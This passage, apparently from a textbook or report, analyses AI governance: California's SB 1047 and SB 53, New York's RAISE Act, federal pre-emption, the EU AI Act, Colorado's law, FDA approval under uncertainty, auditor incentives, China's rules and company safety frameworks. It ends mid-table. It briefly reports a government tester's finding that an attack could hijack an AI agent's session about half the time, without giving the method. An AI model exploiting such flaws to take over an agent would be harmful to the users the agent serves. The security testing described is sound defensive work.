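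Legislators don't vote independently, because they hear the same news and follow the same party leaders. Suppose the public is worried about AI in half of all years. In those years each of six legislators has an 80 per cent chance of voting for a safety bill, and in the other years the chance is 20 per cent. Each legislator still votes yes half the time overall, but the chance of an even split in any year is only 20 × 0.8³ × 0.2³, or about 8 per cent.

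Correlation between members' votes can also make a single vote more valuable. The seventh member decides every vote if the other six belong to two parties of three that always oppose each other, and none if all six follow one leader. Someone deciding which legislator to approach therefore needs to know both how many others there are and how they vote together.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's Senate Bill 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Before it passed, Wiener weakened it at Anthropic's request so that the state's attorney general could sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent, and not for negligent safety practices beforehand, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill*. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley still opposed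 the bill, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024).

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Overriding the veto would have taken 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly, where fewer than 50 members had voted for the bill, so the veto stood.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system. He then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to follow their recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

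| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Incident reports to the state's emergency office |
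| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on companies earning over $500 million a year |

Wiener also narrowed SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for lawmakers, *SB 53* (2025), lists changes he made to answer opponents. He dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Some safety incidents now count only if they cause harm. Companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, rather than having to publish them.

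The provisions that survived took effect on 1 January 2026 as the country's first law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Any frontier developer must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

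Veto player theory can easily describe Newsom's decisions, but someone could also have invented numbers to fit the opposite result. For example, if having no law is 0 and Newsom's ideal was 3, he would have accepted anything up to 6, so he rejected SB 1047 at 7 and signed SB 53 at 4. Comparing his objections with the bill he signed is more informative. SB 53 has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, so it does nothing about the smaller models he said he was worried about. The main change was in what large developers had to do. This suggests that how demanding the duties were mattered more to him than the rule for which models were covered, although the experts' report and Anthropic's support for SB 53 may also have changed what he would accept.

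LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the state senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, when 21 would have been enough. One more senator's support would have made no difference, but a change in the governor's view was enough to decide whether the bill became law.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul got a similar result without a veto. The legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York's governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. Hochul did so in December 2025, and the amended law follows SB 53 closely. It has no ban on release, and the maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million. It requires companies to report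 incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Two governors therefore removed a ban on releasing dangerous models after their legislatures passed one. A safety group that wants to restore such a ban would do better to find out what a governor would sign than to gather more votes for a bill that already has a majority. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 more hopefully, as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The first public test of that approach comes in 2027, when the emergency office begins sending legislators yearly summaries of the incidents companies report.

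### Overriding the states

Federal *pre-emption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority, without the 60 votes it usually takes to end debate, so they didn't need any Democratic votes to pass the moratorium.

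Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Her no vote would have defeated the bill if no other votes had changed, but party leaders might have found a replacement, because two Republicans had missed the vote and a third had voted "present".

The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The 99 included Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, whose compromise with Marsha Blackburn for a shorter moratorium had collapsed the night before. Senators had little reason to go on record for something that was certain to lose, so the vote doesn't show that all 99 disliked the idea. Later that day the Senate passed the whole bill by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. On a bill that close, a few Republicans who objected to the moratorium had far more influence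 than the 99 to 1 vote suggests.

House Republican leaders tried to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill later in 2025, but gave up. Tsebelis expects officials and judges to become more active when legislators can't change the law, and the administration did act without Congress. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's gives way where it conflicts with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power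 to override state AI laws. The courts had not settled the question by the end of November.

Only Congress can clearly override the states, and its proposals have become narrower. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze on state rules in Obernolte and Trahan's draft. Their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, had narrower limits, but these still covered the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Trahan's November outline would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not backed her changes and that she may go ahead without him.

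Supporters and opponents of pre-emption debated this in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, said that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses and could drive some services out of a state. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill the White House opposed, responded to the idea of a freeze by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports that EPIC's director, Alan Butler, took a middle position and wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

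Schruers has a good point about consumer rules that apply to thousands of firms, such as his example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they can collect to do it. His point about small businesses is much weaker for frontier safety laws, because very few companies train models above 10²⁶ operations. His group also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast points out that most of this is extra tax revenue from the faster use of AI that the group assumed. Even a broad freeze would probably leave states in control of the AI that their own agencies buy, because the pre-emption proposals reviewed in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) exempt state procurement.

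The new Congress will change which members hold the deciding votes. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. If all the Democrats support Trahan's bill, it will still need four Republican senators to end debate. If Trump vetoes it, overriding him will take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. That would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. It is therefore worth a great deal of effort to persuade the fourth most sympathetic Republican senator, and the eleventh too if Trump is likely to use his veto. The Democratic majorities also protect state laws, because a Republican bill to override those laws would have to pass both chambers.

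### Europe's late fight over general-purpose models

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no specific duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Parliament added such duties to its version in June 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular. In November, with negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the companies behind these models instead regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

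Both the Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, have to approve a law like this. In the Council, approval normally takes 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four countries with more than 35 per cent of that population. France, Germany and Italy together had about 47 per cent, so they could have formed a blocking group with any fourth country. The Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the most powerful models to voluntary codes.

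The two sides reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Every company that offers a general-purpose model must provide certain documentation, with some exemptions for open-source models. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies whose models pose a systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A company can use an official code of practice to show that it complies, which gave the three governments a little of what they had asked for.

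Both sides had good reasons to settle. European elections were due in June 2024, so failing to agree in December could have delayed the whole law by a year or more. The talks also covered police use of face recognition, which governments wanted to restrict less than the Parliament did. Each side could therefore give way on one subject to gain on another, a trade that can't be shown by placing their positions on a single line.

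Three governments nearly removed the rules on general-purpose models in about three weeks, after the Parliament had spent many months preparing them. Someone who had won the argument in the Parliament in June and then turned to other work might have seen the rules removed by Christmas.

### Delaying or undoing a law

After a law passes, its opponents can still try to change it before it takes effect. Tsebelis remarks in a footnote that "default outcome" would be a more exact term than "status quo", and it fits better here because companies' duties will begin on the law's start date if legislators do nothing. To prevent that, opponents need to pass a new law, which supporters of the old one may be able to block.

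The EU's strictest duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The technical standards for complying with them were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in May 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. It also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

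Without the standards, companies didn't know how to meet the duties, which gave opponents a strong argument. Even a legislator who liked the original law might prefer a delay. The committees writing the standards had no vote on the Omnibus, but their lateness changed what those who did would accept. The postponed duties cover high-risk uses, not the general-purpose models that caused the fight in 2023.

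Colorado went further and replaced its law. The 2024 version required companies that used AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, to assess its impact and manage the risk of discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but soon raised concerns that it went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI*. Attempts to amend it failed, and legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then challenged the law in court.

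Sponsors introduced the replacement on 1 May 2026, the Senate approved it by 34 votes to 1 on 7 May, and the House approved it by 57 to 6 on 9 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, before any court had ruled and before the old duties began. Most of the bargaining had already happened in a task force that Polis convened, which worked for about six months, according to the Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. An outsider who first noticed the bill in May had less than two weeks to influence it, and by then almost every legislator supported it.

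Companies no longer have to do impact assessments or run risk-management programmes. From January 2027, they must tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them. Someone who is turned down can get an explanation, correct false data and ask for a human to review the decision. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, as saying of the first, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time."

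Colorado's new law is stricter than the old one in some ways. It drops an exemption for small businesses and a legal protection for companies that follow recognised risk standards, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). It also stops developers and the companies using their systems from shifting blame for discrimination by contract. But it removes the duty to look for problems before they hurt someone, which was the part of the old law that mattered most for safety. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* argues that companies may keep their risk programmes anyway to protect themselves in court.

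### Rash laws and a risky status quo

People have defended multiple vetoes for centuries. James Madison argued that the more two chambers differ, the less likely they are to join in a bad scheme. Witold Henisz added an economic argument when he found higher growth and investment in countries whose political systems make it hard to change the rules. Colorado's first AI law needed the agreement of two chambers and a governor, and it still looks like the kind of mistake that multiple vetoes should prevent. Democrats controlled all three, so the veto holders differed little. The ten-year moratorium may also have been rash, since at least one member of the House voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it, but the Senate stopped it.

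The opposing argument is that vetoes protect whatever already exists, including a dangerous situation. Tsebelis takes no side, because whether people want the status quo to be hard to change depends on whether they like it. With AI, the status quo can also get worse without anyone changing a law, a process political scientists call *policy drift*. A rule that was adequate for the models of 2024 may be far too weak for those of 2027.

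Suppose the three players are at 2, 5 and 8, the law starts at 5, and more capable models gradually make it less effective. When it has the effect of a law at 3, two of the players want stricter rules, but the player at 2 blocks them. The law can't change until its effect falls below 2. Even when its effect has fallen to 1, the three can agree only on something between 1 and 3, so they can't restore the effect it had at 5. This delay may be tolerable if the harm builds up slowly, but an accident that could kill thousands of people may happen while two of the players are still trying to persuade the third.

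For frontier AI, the second argument seems stronger where there is no safety law yet. Colorado's legislators undid a law they regretted before its main duties began, but a catastrophe would be permanent. But this assumes that legislators can tell a useful safety law from a useless one. It also doesn't justify removing vetoes in general, because the vetoes that slow a federal safety law have so far also protected California's law from federal pre-emption.

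A legislature can reduce drift without giving up its vetoes by letting another body update a law's details. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to change the 10²⁵ threshold as technology develops, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Wiener removed that power to satisfy opponents, and the state's technology department will instead send the legislature recommendations once a year. Changing which developers are covered will therefore take a new bill, passed by both chambers and signed by the governor.

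## How regulators decide under uncertainty

When a legislature leaves details to a regulator, it also leaves the regulator some of the hardest judgements, because the regulator often has to rule on a product before anyone knows how much harm it will do. The regulator's decision depends on the evidence, on who has to supply it, and on which mistakes the regulator will be blamed for.

### Approval before use, action after harm

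The American systems for new medicines and for software differ mainly in who bears the *burden of proof*. A medicine needs approval before use, so the company has to show that it is safe enough. With most software, the regulator acts after harm has occurred and has to show that the product isn't safe enough.

A simple rule puts a number on "safe enough". Suppose a product brings a benefit B if it is safe and causes a loss H if it is not, and the probability that it is unsafe is p. Approving it is worthwhile when the expected benefit is larger than the expected loss:

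(1 − p) × B > p × H, which is the same as p < B ÷ (B + H)

If the benefit of a safe product (B) is 1 and the harm from an unsafe one (H) is 9, the regulator should approve the product when the probability of harm is below 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

Suppose tests of this product suggest a probability of about 10 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 4 to 20. Neither the company nor the regulator can show which side of the threshold the risk is on, so the product stays off the market if the company has the burden of proof and stays on sale if the regulator has it. The burden of proof therefore matters most when a technology is new and there is little evidence. It also affects how much evidence is produced, since a company that can already sell its product has little reason to run a test that might give the regulator evidence against it.

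The rule gives equal weight to a unit of harm and a unit of lost benefit, but the public notices harm more readily. People injured by an approved drug can be identified, while people who would have recovered with a rejected drug seldom learn that it would have helped them. If the regulator weighs visible harm five times as heavily, H is effectively 45 and the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 46, or about 2 per cent. The regulator would then reject a product with a 5 per cent risk, although it was well worth approving on the original values.

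### What a reputation does to the threshold

The best-known explanation of why a regulator might weigh harm this way comes from studies of the FDA, the American drug regulator. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* describes the agency's reputation as both the main source of its power and a limit on what it can do. Keeping thalidomide off the American market helped the FDA win wider powers in 1962. A good reputation also protects an agency from political attack and helps it recruit. An agency that approved a drug as harmful as thalidomide would risk all of this, while one that delayed a useful drug by six months might face only complaints from the manufacturer.

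The FDA's use of outside advisers fits this account. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, reports that the agency usually follows its advisory committees. When it departs from their advice, it usually does so to be more cautious.

However, organised patients can make the harm from delay visible too. If the regulator in the example also weighs lost benefits five times as heavily, its threshold returns to 10 per cent, or 5 ÷ (5 + 45). In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency now has several faster routes to approval. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that more than one in ten new drugs since 1992 have used accelerated approval, which relies on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking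 tumour, instead of proof that patients live longer.

A regulator may also have a good reason to wait even when the risk is below its threshold. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, builds a mathematical model in which the agency treats approval as irreversible, or reversible only at a cost, and learns about a drug's danger as trials continue. The harm it has observed by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

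where μ is the drug's true danger, σ is the amount of noise in the trials, and z(t) is a random term with a mean of zero and a variance of t. Dividing the observed harm by t gives an estimate of μ with a standard error of σ ÷ √t. A review that lasts four times as long therefore halves the error, so each extra month teaches the agency less than the one before. The agency should approve the drug only when the gain from approval exceeds both the likely damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

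Waiting for more evidence can be worth much more than approving a drug immediately. In the earlier example, with a benefit of 1, a loss of 9 and an 8 per cent risk, immediate approval has an expected value of 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20. Suppose one more trial would settle whether the drug is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.92 × 0.9, or about 0.83, because the regulator would approve the drug only if it proved safe. The advantage of waiting would be smaller if the regulator could approve the drug now and withdraw it at the first sign of harm.

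Withdrawing a drug's approval can take years. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. A later trial found no meaningful benefit, but the agency did not withdraw the approval until 2023, as *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* recounts.

Companies have less reason to cooperate with a regulator once they have its approval. Carpenter (2006), in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, reports that by September 2004 companies had not started 68 per cent of their 1,191 outstanding commitments to study drugs after approval. The FDA couldn't fine them. Its only real penalty was to suspend the drug's approval, which would also have harmed patients who depended on it. The office that had approved a drug also had the final say on later safety questions, and David Graham, an FDA safety scientist,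 told senators that the office regarded such a drug "as its own child". In 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx had been withdrawn because of heart risks, Congress gave the FDA power to require studies and impose fines.

In Carpenter's 2004 model, large firms get faster approvals even though they have no political influence over the agency. The agency knows them better from earlier applications, so it has less to learn about them, and they often reach a new market first, while patients are still pressing for any treatment. Faster approvals for large firms therefore don't prove regulatory capture, and they don't necessarily mean more mistakes. In a related model, Carpenter and Ting (2007) find that larger firms are more likely to get bad products approved when the testing period is short, but that the pattern reverses when it is long.

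### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress passed a law to speed up the FDA's drug reviews. The law let the agency collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency agreed to decide nine out of ten applications on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for the others, reduced to ten months after 1997. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law obliges the FDA to meet these deadlines, though people often call them statutory. Missing them could still cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

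Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, examined whether rushing to meet FDA review deadlines had led to mistakes. They collected approval times for new drugs going back to 1950 so they could compare the years before and after the deadlines began, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Fourteen per cent of the first group later had a serious safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a new "black box" warning (the FDA's strongest), compared with 3 per cent of the second group.

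The FDA said it could not reproduce these figures, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In July 2008 Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings, but said the FDA had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others.

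The correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to about three. Those percentages amount to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so moving a handful from one group to the other would change the result a great deal. The two sides also seem to have classified approvals differently, because only 28 per cent of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected data were approved near a deadline, which is far from a vast majority.

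Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011), using data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. After the deadlines began, a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and the approval rate then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth month. Before 1992, the approval rate in the sixth month had been relatively low.

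Among drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved near a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal on safety grounds. Evidence from advisory committees suggested that this may be because reviewers who run out of time cut short the last stage of their work, when they settle the warnings on the label and plan how to manage known risks.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disagreed in *Time Enough for Safety*. (Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had written the agency's 2008 reply.) They said the data contained clear errors and left out obvious confounders, or other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. After they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Difficulty could be one confounder, since a difficult drug might take longer to review and also be more likely to cause trouble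 later. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, many of which were presumably difficult too.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) provide some independent support in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. They found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and that these drugs have more harmful side effects, including deaths. About a fifth of approvals in their data came in the December surges. National holidays are unrelated to how difficult a drug is to review, which makes time pressure a more convincing explanation here, although officials still choose which files to finish before they leave.

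The studies leave little doubt that deadlines change when regulators decide. Deadlines probably also make drugs less safe, though this is still disputed. Even if they do, they may have been worthwhile because patients got useful drugs sooner. The fees also paid for more reviewers, and Carpenter favours adding staff over setting deadlines, since extra staff can speed up a review without forcing anyone to stop early.

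### Statutes, procedures, courts and budgets

A deadline is one of several ways a legislature can control a regulator that knows more than it does. The most basic is the statute that defines what the agency may do. The legislature can also set procedures the agency must follow. Most American agencies have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain their final choice, so companies and campaigners can object and supply information the agency lacks. Export controls are largely exempt from this requirement, which helps explain how the Commerce Department could reverse its policy on Nvidia's chips within months.

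A budget is a less precise tool. Carpenter and colleagues point out that cutting a slow agency's funds may make it even slower. The source of the money also matters, since drug companies' fees paid for about half of the FDA's spending on new drug reviews in 2008.

Courts decide whether an agency has stayed within its statute, and in the United States their role changed in 2024. Under *Chevron deference*, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) gives the example of a law that let the Energy Department set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". Manufacturers argued that motors of one to three horsepower were not small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's interpretation reasonable, so the department won.

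On 28 June 2024 the Supreme Court ended this doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now have to find the best reading of the law themselves, though they may still give weight to an agency's view if its reasoning persuades them. In the motor case, the department would have to convince the court that its reading was the best one, not just a reasonable one. The ruling did not reopen earlier cases that agencies had won under *Chevron*.

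The dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, shows the difference. The communications regulator adopted strict rules in 2015 and repealed them in 2017 after a change of president. Under *Chevron*, a federal appeals court upheld the first decision and most of the second, although they rested on opposite readings of the same law. The regulator brought the rules back in 2024. In January 2025 another appeals court struck them down because it thought the law did not allow them, so a future regulator can't simply bring them back.

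People who distrust agencies welcome this, and it does make the law more stable. Critics usually object that agencies understand technical subjects better than judges do and can respond faster than Congress. LawAI thinks this objection is especially strong for AI, where an agency may have to stretch an old law to cover something its drafters never imagined. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, would probably rely on its power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices, a phrase from 1938. But the new doctrine applies equally to an agency that stretches a law to weaken regulation.

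Congress can still give an agency discretion if it says so clearly. LawAI gives the example of a law that authorises the Commerce Department to define "frontier model". A court would then ask only whether the definition fell within the discretion Congress had granted. Since no federal agency yet licenses AI models, the effect of *Loper Bright* on frontier AI depends largely on how Congress words its first major AI law. The wording of a single definition could determine whether the regulator can keep up with the technology or has to defend each update in court.

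### Regulators and testers of frontier AI

A regulator of frontier AI would find it hard to apply the approval threshold because nobody has a reliable estimate of p. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, discusses what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. In a 2023 statement to US senators, LawAI suggested basing companies' duties on whether the damage can be undone. Companies would have more duties before release where a harm would be difficult to contain or remedy. For other harms, they would have duties to detect and fix problems quickly. This resembles Carpenter's reasoning about drugs, in which the value of waiting depends on how hard it is to reverse a mistake.

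The European Union has gone furthest in imposing duties on companies before they release a new model, but it still doesn't require them to get approval. The AI Act puts the European Commission's AI Office in charge of general-purpose models and divides the burden of proof between companies and the Commission. A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model reaches the Act's threshold for systemic risk, and if it thinks the model poses no such risk, it has to argue the case. The burden shifts to the Commission when it wants a company to reduce a specific risk, because the Commission's own evaluation must first give rise to a "serious and substantiated concern".

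The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

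Outsiders cannot easily tell how the Office is using these powers. The Act lets it open a "structured dialogue" with a company before it formally demands information, and officials must keep what they learn confidential. The Commission must also give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to answer before it can impose a fine. The number of fines in the first few months would therefore be a poor measure of the Office's work. A lack of fines could mean that companies added safeguards after difficult meetings with the Office or that the Office asked no difficult questions, and no public record would show which.

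Britain and the United States have expert testers instead of a regulator with such powers. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Neither can block a release. If they find something alarming, they can tell the company and the government, but the company decides what to do about it.

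This arrangement works well when the company wants to know about flaws in its system. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that could use websites on a person's behalf. An attack that exploited them could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The fix was quick and clearly in the company's interest, however, so the case doesn't show what would happen if testers recommended a three-month delay. The testers also depend on the company for access and usually work towards a launch date that it has chosen. If the drug studies are right about time pressure, testers are most likely to miss something in the last few days before a launch.

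### Paying the auditor

A third approach is to have private firms do the checking. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires no outside audits, but 2026 laws in Illinois and California give private auditors a role in overseeing AI. The White House accord also relies on private auditors. How well this works will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on what happens after a bad report.

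The best evidence on how auditors' pay affects their reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a field experiment that changed this system for randomly selected plants. The regulator assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some measurements as a check. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less.

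Under the accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, much as the factories did before the experiment. A smoke reading can be checked against a second reading, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous. That disagreement limits the comparison, but it also makes it easier for an auditor to please a client. Anyone trying to strengthen an audit law could start by asking for a public body to assign auditors, which costs companies little and may matter more than the length of the checklist.

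### How China drafts its AI rules

China comes closer to requiring approval before use. Its main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also controls what people may publish online. A company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered with the CAC. The assessment deals largely with political content, so a model could pass it easily and still be dangerous in other ways.

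The CAC usually publishes a draft, takes comments for about a month and then issues a revised rule, often jointly with other ministries. Its rules on generative AI went through this process in 2023. The 11 April draft required companies to ensure that everything their systems generated was true and accurate, which no language model could do. It also gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. Chinese scholars and companies objected that such rules would hold back the industry.

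The final version came out in July and took effect on 15 August. Six other bodies signed it, including the ministries responsible for science and industry. It requires companies to take "effective measures" to improve accuracy, drops the three-month deadline and exempts systems that are not offered to the public in China. A company could now comply by making a reasonable effort, whereas under the draft officials could have punished almost any developer they chose.

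In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traces the ideas in these rules to scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies, who develop and debate proposals before officials adopt some of them. Companies can influence even the vocabulary. China's 2022 rules on AI-generated images and video use the term "deep synthesis", a neutral phrase that the technology company Tencent had promoted in place of "deepfake".

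The critics' influence in 2023 is harder to judge. The changes match their complaints, but the economic ministries wanted growth anyway, and the negotiations between ministries were private. Critics in China must also work within limits the Communist Party sets. They could argue about retraining deadlines, but the April draft's requirement that AI content uphold "core socialist values" stayed in the final rules.

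## How AI companies decide to train, release or stop

A company doesn't need government approval to release a frontier model in the United States or Europe, so its executives make the decision that a regulator would make for a new drug. The largest developers have published *safety frameworks*, policies that specify which safeguards are required at given levels of AI capability. California's SB 53 makes these frameworks binding, but each company still writes its own.

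### From a test result to a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only *severe harm*, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the company's foundation for managing the most serious risks. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the *High* level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the *Critical* level needs them during development too. For example, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

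When OpenAI wants to release a new model, staff first run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to learn the most an attacker could get out of it. They treat the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people may later find better ways to use it.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which judges whether the model has reached a threshold. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model has reached it. But the group also weighs other evidence and can ask for more, such as laboratory studies or outside experts' attempts to misuse the model. If the model has reached a threshold, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose other conditions, such as giving access only to trusted customers.

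At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The advisory group can't block a launch by withholding its advice, because the company's leaders may decide without that advice. The leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

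The group probably has the most influence when it judges whether a model has reached the High threshold. If it finds that the model has, the chief executive can't release it without adequate safeguards except by openly breaching the company's policy. If it finds that the model falls just short, it may recommend no further action.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follow a similar sequence. The table uses the 2025 versions of all three, and Anthropic has since revised its policy.

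| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
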